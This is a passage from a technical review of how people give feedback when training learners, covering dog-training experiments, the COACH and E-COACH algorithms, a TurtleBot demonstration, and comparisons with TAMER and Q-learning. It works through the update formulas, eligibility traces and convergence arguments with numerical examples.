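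The second set of experiments is the most relevant to the advantage. The 37 people who trained a single scripted dog over eight days gave less praise for correct steps as it improved, but still gave clear praise at the end. To test whether the praise would disappear if the dog behaved well for longer, Ho and colleagues had another 41 people train a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days in a row. Praise for correct steps on the path fell by about 0.05 a day, but on the day after the perfect run it averaged 0.43, close to the 0.5 that marked "Good dog!" on the scale.

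A dog that always takes the right step has an advantage of zero on that step, so a trainer who followed the advantage would have stopped praising it days earlier. The mixed baseline fails too, because the dog's current and target behaviour are the same. People praised this dog for its good habit and scolded the steady dog for its poor one, although both did exactly what they always did. This is a serious problem for any rule based only on the learner's usual behaviour. Feedback seems to depend partly on whether the action is correct and partly on whether it is an improvement.

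The communication account is consistent with both parts. A scolding is useful information for a dog with a settled bad habit because the dog is likely to repeat the behavior. Praise for a perfect dog is nearly redundant, which may be why trainers give less of it, but it is still true and takes little effort. Praise for the improving dog could mean "that's better" rather than "that's correct".

There is also evidence that people interpret feedback in light of what the teacher thinks of them. Ho and colleagues describe a "praise/criticism paradox" from work by Meyer and others. People who believed that a teacher did not know their ability took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. People who believed that the teacher did know it took them the opposite way, because praise suggested that the teacher expected little of them. If learners read feedback against an expected standard, teachers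 may well give it that way too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to be as effective as a harmful one, so feedback might work without being proportional to anything.

The account's weakness is that it predicts little in advance. Praise and punishment would both fit the improving dog's step, because a trainer could sensibly communicate either "that's better" or "that's wrong." Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't support strong predictions about exact responses. In their 2015 paper, they also say that their simple model, in which feedback only marks an action as right or wrong, doesn't fully explain either state training or the decline in praise. They suggest adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner has already learned,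 which would make communicative feedback policy-dependent as well.

In Ho and colleagues' third set of experiments, people adapted little to the kind of learner they had. In each of three versions, 180 people spent ten game days training learners that actually learned. Four of the six kinds of learner collected reward, and the other two used action signalling. The learners appeared as dogs in two versions and, in the third, as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

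People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they taught the whole task much more successfully to the learners that used action signalling. The others got caught in positive reward cycles. Trainers could have fixed this by praising the intermediate steps less, but in the first version, average praise for those steps did not differ reliably between the two groups of learners. This is strong evidence that people don't treat feedback as reward to be collected. It also suggests a limit to policy dependence, because the learners behaved very differently by the end, yet their trainers barely changed how they graded these steps.

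### The policy the trainer has in mind

The advantage in the formula is relative to the learner's real policy, which trainers can only estimate. If they misjudge the policy, their feedback could differ from the true advantage even if they follow the rule perfectly.

People are better at judging how good a learner is than how much it has improved. The correlation of 0.85 for judgments of improvement comes from the 2015 paper by Ho and colleagues. Their 2019 article, which appears to analyse the same 37 people, gives only 0.44 for improvement but 0.95 for ability. In the longer experiment, the figures were 0.49 and 0.93. The lower figures for improvement seem safer to rely on, since the later article reports similar values for two groups of people. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more of a learner's actions to judge its improvement than its ability.

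This is fairly encouraging for the advantage account, which requires the trainer to know the learner's current level but not how fast it is changing. However, the participants gave one overall rating per day, while the advantage requires a separate estimate for each state. A learner might do very well on the path and very badly at the door.

Trainers also have assumptions about how a learner learns, and Chuang and colleagues devised a way to identify them. They first proved that a perfect teacher, who knows exactly how the learner works, can teach every learner in a broad family of Q-learners equally fast, provided the learners start with the same preferences. In their task with four tiles and a door, such a teacher needs 11 steps on average, whatever the learner's discount factor or learning rate. So if people teach some of these learners better than others, the successful ones must be closer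 to what people expect a learner to be like.

People did best with learners that gave little weight to future rewards and changed a lot after each signal, though they still taught much less well than the perfect teacher. This suggests that trainers expect a single "no" to have a large and immediate effect. It is less clear that they expect learners to ignore future rewards. When Ho and colleagues asked their first 39 participants, 35 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. People may believe that dogs add up rewards but not take this into account when they teach.

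If trainers expect quick results, this could explain the feedback on the steady dog. To someone who had already scolded it twice, its third step to the left would fall short of the behaviour they thought they had taught. Participants in Ho and colleagues' 37-person experiment did believe that their feedback was working, even though the dog followed a script. They rated its responsiveness at 3.45 out of 5 on average, and nobody chose the lowest rating.

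This idea gives the mixed baseline again. If a trainer thinks the learner's policy has moved part of the way towards the target, the state's value under that imagined policy lies between its current and target values. In the dog's starting square, the formula is the same as before, but w now stands for how much change the trainer expects. The trainer can't expect too much change, though, because a trainer who thought two scoldings had fully taught the improving dog the good route would also have punished its step left.

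To test this, researchers would have to measure what trainers believe about the learner as well as the feedback they give. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) describes a suitable measure for a robot that learns to sort objects into bins. The teacher rates how well the robot understands a sorting rule, and the researchers subtract the robot's actual performance on that rule. In the dog experiment, researchers could get a similar measure by asking trainers what they expect the dog to do just before it acts. This would show whether the steady dog's trainers were punishing it for a habit they recognised or for not making a correction they expected.

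## How does COACH turn feedback into a better policy?

COACH is a modified version of actor-critic methods, a standard family of reinforcement-learning algorithms with two parts. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the actions and is stored as a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The *critic* estimates the value of each state under the current policy and uses those estimates to judge each action. COACH keeps the actor but replaces the critic with a person who judges the actions.

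### What the person replaces

An ordinary critic compares each step with what it expected. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*, δ:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and r is the reward for the step. The actor makes the action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the dog cuts through the flower bed nine times in ten, so the garden gate is worth 2.4 to it. If it takes the detour instead, the first step earns nothing but leads to a spot worth about 6.6, because the dog is now on course for the door. Discounting by 0.9 gives about 6, so the error is 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, which is also the detour's advantage. If a step can lead to several different states, a single error may be above or below the advantage, but the errors average out to it as long as the critic's values are accurate.

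MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH on the match between trainers' feedback and the advantage. If a trainer's feedback resembles the advantage, the algorithm can use it in place of the temporal-difference error, so it needs no critic. This saves a lot of learning, because a critic needs a reward function and many attempts at the task before its estimates are any good. However, the algorithm has no way to correct for a trainer whose signals don't resemble the advantage.

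An actor-critic method can also keep its critic and treat the person's signals as reward. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a 2011 project in which Patrick Pilarski and others used signals from a person to train a controller for a prosthetic arm. Unlike COACH, such a method learns to predict future praise, so the learner may seek out places where praise is frequent and fall into positive reward cycles.

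### The update

After an action *a* in state *s* that receives feedback *f*, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The last term, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them the opposite way.

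The formula comes from a 1999 result by Richard Sutton and others, which gives the direction that most improves a policy's expected reward. That direction is a sum over all the actions in each state, but a learner takes one action at a time and takes some more often than others. COACH therefore divides each update by the action's probability, so that common actions don't count for more just because they come up more often. The formula above already includes this division, because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity.

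To work through one step, suppose the dog has a *softmax* policy, which gives each action a number called a preference and turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

The dog has a preference of 2.197 for the flower bed and 0 for the detour, so it chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. It takes the detour, and its owner gives feedback of +3.6. The learning rate is 0.05, which MacGlashan and colleagues used in their simulations.

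1. For a softmax policy, the gradient for the chosen action's preference is 1 minus its probability, here 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For the other action, it is minus that action's probability, or −0.9. Wu (2023) gives the general form in a set of lecture slides.
2. The detour's preference rises by 0.05 × 3.6 × 0.9 = 0.162, and the flower bed's falls by the same amount.
3. The preferences are now 2.035 and 0.162, which puts the probability of the detour at about 13.3 per cent, up from 10.

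If the dog had cut through the flowers as usual, the feedback would have been −0.4 and the gradient only 0.1. The gap between the preferences would have closed by 0.004 instead of 0.324, and the probability of the detour would have stayed at almost exactly 10 per cent. Scolding the dog once for a habit changes its policy very little, although it cuts through the flowers nine times as often as it takes the detour.

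Once the dog takes the detour nine times in ten, praise for it has shrunk to +0.4 and the gradient has shrunk to 0.1, so the updates shrink faster than the praise does. Each round of praise now raises the detour's probability by less than 0.05 percentage points.

### What happens if the trainer uses a different baseline

Trainers may judge an action against a standard somewhere between the learner's habit and the target, which would explain why people scolded the steady dog. The table uses the same example to show whether this harms COACH. It gives the amount by which one visit to the gate narrows the gap between the dog's preferences for the flower bed and the detour, when the dog still takes the flower bed nine times in ten.

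| What the trainer gives | Feedback for detour | Feedback for flower bed | Shift after detour | Shift after flower bed | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +3.6 | −0.4 | +0.324 | +0.004 | +0.036 |
| Action value, with no baseline | +6 | +2 | +0.540 | −0.020 | +0.036 |
| Halfway between habit and target | +1.8 | −2.2 | +0.162 | +0.022 | +0.036 |

The average shift is the same in all three rows. Adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state changes single updates but not their average, because the action probabilities always sum to 1. MacGlashan and colleagues' condition for the update therefore allows the trainer to subtract any amount that does not depend on the action. A trainer whose feedback is stricter or more generous than the advantage by the same amount for every action in a state should still teach the right thing on average.

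The average update is a less reliable guide in a short training session. A trainer who grades by action value praises the flower bed on nine visits out of ten, and each time the dog becomes slightly more likely to choose it again. Only the large updates from the rare detours offset this, so a dog that happens not to try the detour for a while will learn to favor the flower bed. The argument from averages also requires the trainer to shift the feedback for every action equally, but people who stop responding to a common action because they are used to it shift the feedback for that action only.

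MacGlashan and colleagues argue from this update that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But Shah and colleagues later showed that COACH can behave sub-optimally.

### Real-time COACH, line by line

So far, each signal has belonged to the action just before it. This doesn't work for a robot that makes 30 decisions a second, because by the time a person presses a button the robot has made several more decisions. Real-time COACH is the version for live training. It starts with a policy, a learning rate, a delay *d* measured in decisions, and a set of decay rates λ, each with its own *eligibility trace*. A trace is a running record of recent decisions, and all the traces start at zero. The algorithm then repeats four steps for as long as the learner runs:

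1. Draw an action from the current policy and carry it out.
2. Observe the next state, add up the feedback that has arrived, and note which trace the trainer has chosen.
3. Update every trace by shrinking it and adding the decision from *d* steps ago.
4. Change the policy's parameters in the direction of the chosen trace, multiplied by the learning rate and the feedback.

In symbols, the last two steps are

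$$e_{\lambda} \leftarrow \lambda\, e_{\lambda} + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d}) \quad \text{for every trace}$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, e_{\lambda} \quad \text{for the chosen trace}$$

With a single trace, λ = 0 and *d* = 0, this is the simple update again.

The trainer has only a few buttons but may want to give stronger or weaker feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues borrow a solution from TAMER, in which the trainer presses a button several times in quick succession and the algorithm adds up the presses. If the trainer presses nothing, the sum is zero and the policy doesn't change. The traces still keep recording, so a later press can reward decisions that got no feedback at the time.

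People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. Wang gives several reasons for this besides reaction time. Trainers need a moment to see what the robot is doing, they get no clear sign of where one action ends if the robot never pauses, they may need to think, and their signal takes time to reach the robot. The algorithm therefore uses a delay *d* to skip the most recent decisions, which the trainer cannot have been judging yet.

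**Traces.** The delay is a single number but people's reaction times vary, and some feedback is about a whole stretch of behaviour. Written out in full, the trace is a weighted sum of past decisions:

$$e_\lambda = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^{k}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_{t-d-k}, a_{t-d-k})$$

The newest decision that counts has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. With λ near 0, a press mainly affects one decision, and with λ near 1 it affects a long history. The algorithm calculates each gradient when the decision enters the trace and doesn't recalculate it, so a long trace contains gradients from earlier versions of the policy.

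TAMER handles delay by dividing each signal among recent decisions according to a probability distribution over how late the signal might be. As Poole and Lee point out, COACH has no such distribution and relies on the fixed delay and the smooth decay of the traces.

Real-time COACH keeps several traces at once because a trainer might want to correct the last half-second of behavior and then reward the last half-minute. Each button press uses one trace. The trainer can pick it explicitly, or the designers can tie a trace to each feedback value so that the button pressed determines which trace is used.

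Wang gives another reason for having several traces. In a pilot study, some trainers gave feedback so often that it destabilised learning. Wang notes that a trace can cause this when the trainer signals only the sign of the advantage and not its size. An example suggests why. Suppose a learner makes one mistake, which the trainer marks −1, and then takes nine correct steps, which the trainer marks +1 each. With λ = 0.95 and no delay, the mistake stays in the trace during all nine rounds of praise and receives about +7 from them. Its net feedback is about +6, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat it. Now suppose the trainer gives −3.6 for the mistake and +0.4 for each correct step, like the advantages of the dog that has nearly mastered the detour. The praise then contributes about +2.8, and the mistake ends up with about −0.8, so the learner becomes less likely to repeat it.

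Wang recommends giving trainers one channel with λ near zero for frequent, local feedback and another with a larger λ for judging longer histories. This matters because ordinary trainers seem unlikely to scale their praise as finely as the advantage requires. Those who used Ho and colleagues' slider mostly kept to its marked points.

### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a Kinect camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose one of five actions: drive forward, drive backward, turn clockwise, turn counterclockwise or do nothing. The trainer stood nearby and used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1 and to pause or restart training.

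The robot did not learn from raw images. Its tasks involved a pink ball that the trainer could move and a fixed cylinder with an orange top, and the researchers built image features by hand to pick out these two objects:

- They turned each camera image into two maps, one for the colour of the ball and one for the colour of the cylinder.
- They reduced each map to an 8 × 8 grid by adding up the colour in each region.
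- They passed each cell through three thresholds that saturate at different levels. An object looks larger from close up, so the thresholds give a rough sense of distance.
- They took the maximum over overlapping 2 × 8 blocks of the grid, which leaves seven numbers per map and threshold if the blocks stay within the grid, or 42 in all.

The policy was a softmax over five preferences, one for each action. Each preference was a weighted sum of the features plus a default term for when the robot saw neither object. A tanh function kept the default term between −1 and 1. The policy had only a couple of hundred adjustable numbers, and the researchers' features already handled much of the visual processing. The task was still difficult because the features were noisy, a single image didn't contain everything relevant to the decision, and the trainer couldn't see what the robot perceived.

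The delay was six decisions, or 0.198 seconds, which is at the fast end of human reaction times. The +1 and −1 buttons used a trace with λ = 0.95, and the +4 button used one with λ = 0.9999. These rates look similar but behave very differently:

| Button | λ | Time for a decision's weight to halve | Weight of a decision two minutes earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0.95 | about 0.45 seconds | effectively zero |
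| +4 | 0.9999 | about 3.8 minutes | about 0.7 |

With the short trace, about 62 per cent of the total weight falls on decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press, and the rest falls on older ones. The long trace gives nearly the same weight to the latest decision as to the first one in a two-minute session. Because the published algorithm never empties its traces, the +4 button rewards almost everything the robot has done since training began, including any mistakes. The button also has a much larger effect than its value alone would produce. After two minutes, the long trace has a total weight of about 3,000, compared with 20 for the short one, although much of this can cancel out when the robot has done different things in similar situations. A trainer would have to save the button for the end of a good run.

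The same settings served for all five behaviours:

- *Push–pull*: drive to the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- *Hide*: reverse if the ball is close, and turn to face elsewhere if it is distant.
- *Ball following*: drive to the ball.
- *Alternate*: go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- *Cylinder navigation*: drive to the cylinder.

The trainer taught push–pull, hide and ball following directly. In the hide task, according to Wang, the trainer gave negative feedback when the robot went near the ball and positive feedback when it moved away.

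To teach the behavior called "alternate", the trainer first taught the robot to drive to the ball and turn away when it got close. The trainer then swapped the ball for the cylinder and taught the same thing. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them, although nobody had trained it to. The robot doesn't need to remember which object it visited last, because turning away from one eventually brings the other into view.

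The trainer taught the robot cylinder navigation through *lure training*, a technique in which an animal trainer teaches an animal to follow an object and then uses the object to lead it through a more complex behaviour. Using the ball as the lure, the trainer taught the robot to follow it, led the robot to the cylinder and then pressed +4 to reinforce the whole sequence of turning to face the cylinder, driving towards it and stopping on arrival. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

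This works because of the long trace and the image features. The robot could see the cylinder while it followed the ball, so the trace recorded each action with the features of both objects. The +4 then strengthened the link between driving forward and seeing the cylinder as well as the ball. In Wang's slightly different account, the trainer gives +4 for helpful actions along the way. If so, the robot may have depended less on a single reward reinforcing much earlier actions.

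COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, or about 3,600 decisions. That includes the time the trainer spent checking the result by watching the robot without giving feedback.

The speed is impressive, but MacGlashan and colleagues describe their results as qualitative and don't report how many times they trained each behaviour, how often training failed or how accurately the robot performed. The only trainer, a co-author, deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns, and presumably knew which button applied feedback to the whole session so far. The study shows that an expert who gives policy-dependent feedback can train a real robot quickly with COACH, but not that an ordinary person would.

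### Where TAMER failed

The researchers also trained the robot with TAMER because it was the only comparable method that had worked on a similar robot. According to Wang, they left out SABL and Advise because earlier studies had demonstrated those methods only on problems small enough to list every state in a table. TAMER used the same image features as COACH and spread each feedback signal evenly over the decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

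TAMER learned push–pull, hide and ball following but failed at alternate and cylinder navigation. In every task, it tended to forget what it had learned, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback after teaching it something new. In the alternate task, the robot lost some of its behaviour towards the ball after the trainer taught it about the cylinder, and it drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the fact that TAMER treats feedback as a number to predict, since new feedback in a similar situation can change the prediction. They also constructed a case where praise made TAMER drop the behaviour the trainer was praising.

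Not all of TAMER's failures bear on whether feedback is policy-dependent. In lure training, a reward has to be credited to a long stretch of earlier behaviour. TAMER's window ended at 0.8 seconds, while COACH had a trace that lasted for minutes, so COACH might have done better on this task even if it were wrong to treat feedback as an advantage. Testing COACH with only the short trace would have been a useful comparison, but MacGlashan and colleagues don't report one. TAMER's forgetting is more relevant because it comes from how TAMER interprets feedback.

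The comparison also covers only the basic form of TAMER. Poole and Lee note that it is unclear how COACH would compare with later versions, such as an actor-critic TAMER or one that also learns from the environment's reward.

### The robot used a different update

The TurtleBot did not use the update from the worked example. In the robot's version, feedback directly changes the preference for the action that the robot took, and the algorithm doesn't take the gradient of the policy's probabilities. For the dog with two preferences, this becomes

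$$\Delta\theta_a = \alpha f$$

for the chosen action, and the other preference stays the same. MacGlashan and colleagues say that this variant communicates preferences to the learner more quickly.

In the example, that is true for common actions but not for rare ones. When the dog takes its usual route through the flowers and receives −0.4, the gap between the preferences closes by 0.02, five times as much as under the published update. When it takes the rare detour and receives +3.6, the gap closes by 0.18, compared with 0.324 under the published update. The difference is greatest for firm habits. If the dog went through the flowers 99 times in 100, one scolding would change the gap 50 times as much under the robot's version. This is useful to a trainer who wants to break a habit quickly, without waiting for the learner to try something else.

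The price is that the trainer's baseline now matters. These are the average shifts towards the detour per visit, for the same three kinds of feedback as before:

| What the trainer gives | Published update | Robot's update |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +0.036 | +0.036 |
| Action value, with no baseline | +0.036 | −0.060 |
| Halfway between habit and target | +0.036 | +0.108 |

If the feedback is exactly the advantage, the two updates agree on average. If the trainer praises every action that has some value, the robot's version strengthens the choice of the flower bed only because the dog chooses it so often. If the trainer is stricter than the advantage, as the people who scolded the steady dog were, the robot's version learns three times as fast.

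MacGlashan and colleagues' convergence argument applies to the published update and doesn't automatically carry over to the version the robot used. Their trainer gave less praise as the robot improved, which should have kept the feedback fairly close to the advantage. A trainer who kept praising merely acceptable behavior could have made it harder for the robot to learn anything better.

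## When does COACH converge, and how do other learners fare on the same feedback?

MacGlashan and colleagues claim that COACH converges to a local optimum if the trainer's feedback is right on average. Four years later, Shah and colleagues found a gap in this argument and proposed a variant that closes it. Both groups also compared learners in simulations where a program gave feedback based exactly on the advantage.

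### The argument from the policy gradient

Let ρ be the total discounted reward that a policy earns on average from the start of a task. In the 1999 result by Sutton and others, the direction that raises ρ fastest adds up a contribution g(s) from every state:

$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\, g(s), \qquad g(s) = \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$$

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. COACH divides each update by the action's probability, which offsets how often the learner takes that action. If the feedback for an action averages Q minus some amount v(s), the average update in that state is therefore proportional to

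$$\sum_a \big[Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a) = g(s) - v(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(s,a)$$

The last term is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, which leaves g(s). If the learner also visits states in proportion to d(s), its average update follows the gradient, and small enough steps lead to a local optimum.

This is why a shifted baseline left COACH's average update unchanged in the earlier example of the dog at the gate. The condition concerns averages, so a trainer can also be erratic, as long as the errors cancel out.

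Researchers who use policy gradients deliberately subtract a baseline. *Coordinate-wise Control Variates for Deep Policy Gradients* (2021) explains that learning speed depends heavily on how much individual updates vary, and that a good baseline reduces this variation without changing the average update. In this setting, a poor baseline slows learning but doesn't push the learner toward the wrong behavior.

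Real trainers are unlikely to meet the rest of the condition exactly, because they can only estimate the learner's policy and their feedback must also be the right size. In the deep-learning version of COACH, the trainer can give only −1, 0 or 1, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) says these values indicate only the direction of the step.

Suppose a dog takes the detour nine times in ten and otherwise goes through the flower bed. The advantages of the two actions, +0.4 and −3.6 respectively, average zero over many visits. A trainer who can give only +1 for the detour and −1 for the flower bed averages +0.8 per visit. With two actions and no trace, this positive average does no lasting harm, because the better action still gets the higher grade. It does matter once a trace spreads each signal over earlier decisions.

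### How a trace turns a baseline into a reward

Real-time COACH applies each signal to recent decisions through an eligibility trace, and the weight of a decision shrinks by a factor λ with every step. We can add up the same updates from the point of view of a single decision. Ignoring the delay, the decision at time t receives the total

$$G_t = f_t + \lambda f_{t+1} + \lambda^2 f_{t+2} + \dots$$

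This has the same form as a discounted sum of rewards, with λ as the discount factor. Shah and colleagues use this rearrangement in their proofs, as does *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Variance-Reduced Policy-Dependant Human Feedback* (Sow and Taylor, 2021).

Now suppose each signal is the advantage plus an offset c(s), which is positive for a generous trainer and negative for a harsh one. Shah and colleagues prove that, under a fixed policy, the advantages of later actions average zero whatever the learner does now. On average, the decision therefore receives

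$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + c(s_t) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[c(s_{t+1})] + \lambda^2\, \mathbb{E}[c(s_{t+2})] + \dots$$

The term c(s_t) is the same for every action, so it cancels as before. The later terms don't cancel, because the learner's action influences which states come next. The learner is therefore trained as if reaching a state s gave it a reward of c(s). This encourages it to prolong the task if the feedback is generous and to end it quickly if the feedback is harsh. This conclusion follows from the equations of MacGlashan and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, but neither group draws it, and nobody seems to have tested it with human trainers.

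The dog at the garden gate shows how large the effect can be. Its three routes to the door take two, three and six steps, and we again assume that it finishes whichever route it starts. The table gives the total that each route's first step receives when λ is 0.95, the value for the TurtleBot's shorter trace. The two middle columns leave out amounts that are the same for all three routes.

| Route | Steps | Trainer gives the advantage | Trainer is 1.2 points stricter on every step | Trainer gives the action value |
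|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 11.5 |
| Paved path | 3 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 25.7 |
| Detour | 6 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 40.7 |

With exact advantages, the trace does no harm and the path comes out best. The strict trainer penalizes every step, so the longer detour looks worse than trampling the flowers, and the dog would learn to trample them if the path were closed. The trainer who grades by action value teaches the dog to take the longest route, because every extra step brings another large reward. MacGlashan and colleagues say that feedback equal to the action value gives a convergent algorithm. That is true of the update without a trace, but it doesn't extend to the version for live training.

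A baseline between the learner's current behavior and the target would have a subtler effect. Its offset is zero where the learner already does what the trainer wants, and most negative where the learner has the most left to learn. With a trace, this offset would push the learner away from the parts of the task it does worst, so it would practice them less. The push would fade as the learner got better at those parts.

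### Why praise can teach a learner not to finish

A trainer who grades by the advantage doesn't reward going round in circles. When a step leads to a definite next state, the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the task's own reward. Around a loop, each state's value is added once and subtracted once, so with γ = 1 the values cancel and only the task's rewards remain. If the trainer adds an offset of c to every step, each lap earns an extra c times the length of the loop. The learner can repeat this for as long as the trainer keeps responding, which creates a positive reward cycle.

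In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem and traced it to people's general bias towards positive feedback. They found that, in tasks that end at a goal, learners that plan ahead to collect a person's reward did well only if they discounted future reward heavily.

For example, suppose a dog is one step from the door, and its trainer gives +1 for each correct step and 0 for any other step. Going in earns 1 and ends the session. Repeatedly stepping back and then forward earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 that is 4.7, and it exceeds 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62, so a dog that gives enough weight to future rewards will keep stepping back and forth instead of going in.

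In a later preprint, Knox and Stone (2014) changed the task instead, converting simple tasks that end at a goal into continuing ones. This reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. If a new attempt starts as soon as the learner reaches the goal, finishing no longer cuts off the praise, and a constant amount of extra praise per step adds the same total to every policy. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how their algorithm, VI-TAMER, first learns TAMER's model of the person's feedback and then plans ahead with it, using a discount factor close to 1.

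The remedy worked when the algorithm updated its estimates for every state in full sweeps. But Knox and Stone report in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* that when it updated nearby states more often than distant ones, people's positive bias caused problems even in continuing tasks. COACH is closer to the second case because it learns only about states it has visited, so a continuing task may not be enough to protect it.

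### The missing discount factor

Shah and colleagues wanted an algorithm that works under each of three kinds of feedback:

- *Reward feedback* is the task's immediate reward for the step, with no thought for the future.
- *Policy feedback* is 1 if the action matches the target policy and 0 otherwise.
- *Advantage feedback* is the advantage under the learner's current policy.

Their objection to COACH concerns the visit count d(s) in the policy gradient. This count discounts later visits, but a live learner doesn't visit states in discounted proportions. With γ at 0.9, the policy gradient gives a decision at step 10 about 35 per cent of the weight of a decision at the start. COACH weights them equally, so its updates follow a slightly different gradient.

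Shah and colleagues use a five-state example to show that discounting matters. The learner starts in the middle and can go left for a total reward of about 14 or right for about 10. Left is the better choice when the discount factor γ is above 0.6, and right is better when it is below. The figures fit a reward of 4 followed by 10 on the left, and 10 followed by nothing on the right, since 4 + 10γ equals 10 when γ is 0.6. They argue that COACH ignores γ and so acts as if it were 1, which sends it left even if the trainer cares mostly about immediate reward.

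The example is only a limited problem for COACH, because its trace also discounts future feedback. If the trainer gives the immediate rewards as feedback, the decision to go left receives 4 + 10λ and the decision to go right receives 10. COACH therefore goes left if λ is above 0.6 and right if it is below. Setting λ equal to γ would give the correct choice here, as long as the start is the only state with a real choice. Sow and Taylor make this link explicit by using λ in place of the discount factor in their version of the algorithm.

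λ cannot give later decisions less weight. If every state has its own parameters, this only affects how fast the learner improves in each state. If states share parameters, it can also change the final policy, because a change that helps in one state may hurt in another. The TurtleBot's policy shared parameters across states. When two scenes look alike to the robot but need different actions, its policy must compromise between them, and the weights determine that compromise.

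### E-COACH and what its theorems prove

Shah and colleagues' variant, Episodic COACH or E-COACH, runs in episodes with a definite start. It empties the trace at the start of each episode and doesn't let it decay. It then multiplies every update by γ raised to the number of steps since the episode began. The decision at step t therefore receives

$$\gamma^t \big( f_t + \gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots \big)$$

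The factor in front supplies the missing weight, and the powers of γ in the brackets discount later feedback.

For reward feedback, Shah and colleagues show that E-COACH's average update over an episode equals that of REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that strengthens each action according to the total reward that followed it. E-COACH therefore follows the policy gradient, as REINFORCE does. Citing earlier theory, they say it converges to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some change to the policy would still improve it. They add that people rarely grade by immediate reward, so this case matters least for human trainers.

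The proof for advantage feedback uses the fact that later advantages average zero. This leaves only the advantage of the decision itself, so the average update is again the policy gradient. Based on the 2017 argument, Shah and colleagues accept that the original COACH should also converge in this case. But the missing weight that makes them doubt COACH under the other two kinds of feedback also affects this case.

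Both proofs calculate the average update for a policy that stays fixed during an episode, but E-COACH changes the policy after every step. The difference is slight if the learning rate is small. Sow and Taylor avoid it in their episodic version by saving the changes and applying them at the end of the episode.

To prove the theorem for policy feedback, Shah and colleagues treat the 1s and 0s as the reward of a second task, in which the best policy is to match the target at every step. They then show that a learner close to the best policy in the second task is also close to the best in the original. Its loss there is at most Wδ, where δ measures how far the learned action probabilities are from those of an optimal policy, and W bounds the size of the values.

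This result is weaker than the other two for several reasons:

- It assumes that E-COACH gets close to an optimal policy in the second task. The theorem about reward feedback promises only a local optimum or a saddle point, which could be far from optimal.
- Shah and colleagues define W from the value of the starting state, but a step in the proof needs it to cover every state. If the largest rewards are in places the learner seldom reaches, the stated bound can be too small. Taking W over all states repairs this.
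- The proof counts a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the episode ends at the goal, matching the target also ends the rewards, and the dawdling dog shows that a far-sighted learner can then earn more by not finishing. The theorem therefore suits tasks that never end, or trainers who keep giving 1 after the learner has arrived.

E-COACH also has a practical drawback in live training. On the TurtleBot, which makes 30 decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce the weight of praise given ten seconds into an episode to about 5 per cent. This is because the objective gives most weight to the start of an episode, but a person training a robot probably expects late praise to count as much as early praise.

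### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with two other learners in an enlarged version of the dog's garden, a grid of 8 by 5 squares. The learner starts in one corner and must reach the other end of the same row for a reward of 5. Each of the six squares in between gives a reward of −1, so the direct route earns −1 overall. The best route goes around them and takes nine steps.

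One of the other learners was Q-learning, the standard algorithm that estimates long-term value from immediate rewards, with γ at 0.99. Another was a simplified TAMER, which chose the action with the highest score 80 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. COACH had a softmax policy and no trace. A program gave each learner three kinds of feedback:

- *Task feedback* was only the rewards and costs of the grid.
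- *Action feedback* gave +1 for every action that matched an optimal policy, +5 at the goal, −1 for the squares to avoid and 0 otherwise.
- *Improvement feedback* was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy.

The researchers ran each combination 99 times and reported the median number of steps to the goal. They stopped an episode after 1,000 steps.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
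|---|---|---|---|
| Task | learned fastest | could fail to learn | poor with no trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action | performed badly | slightly the best | performed well |
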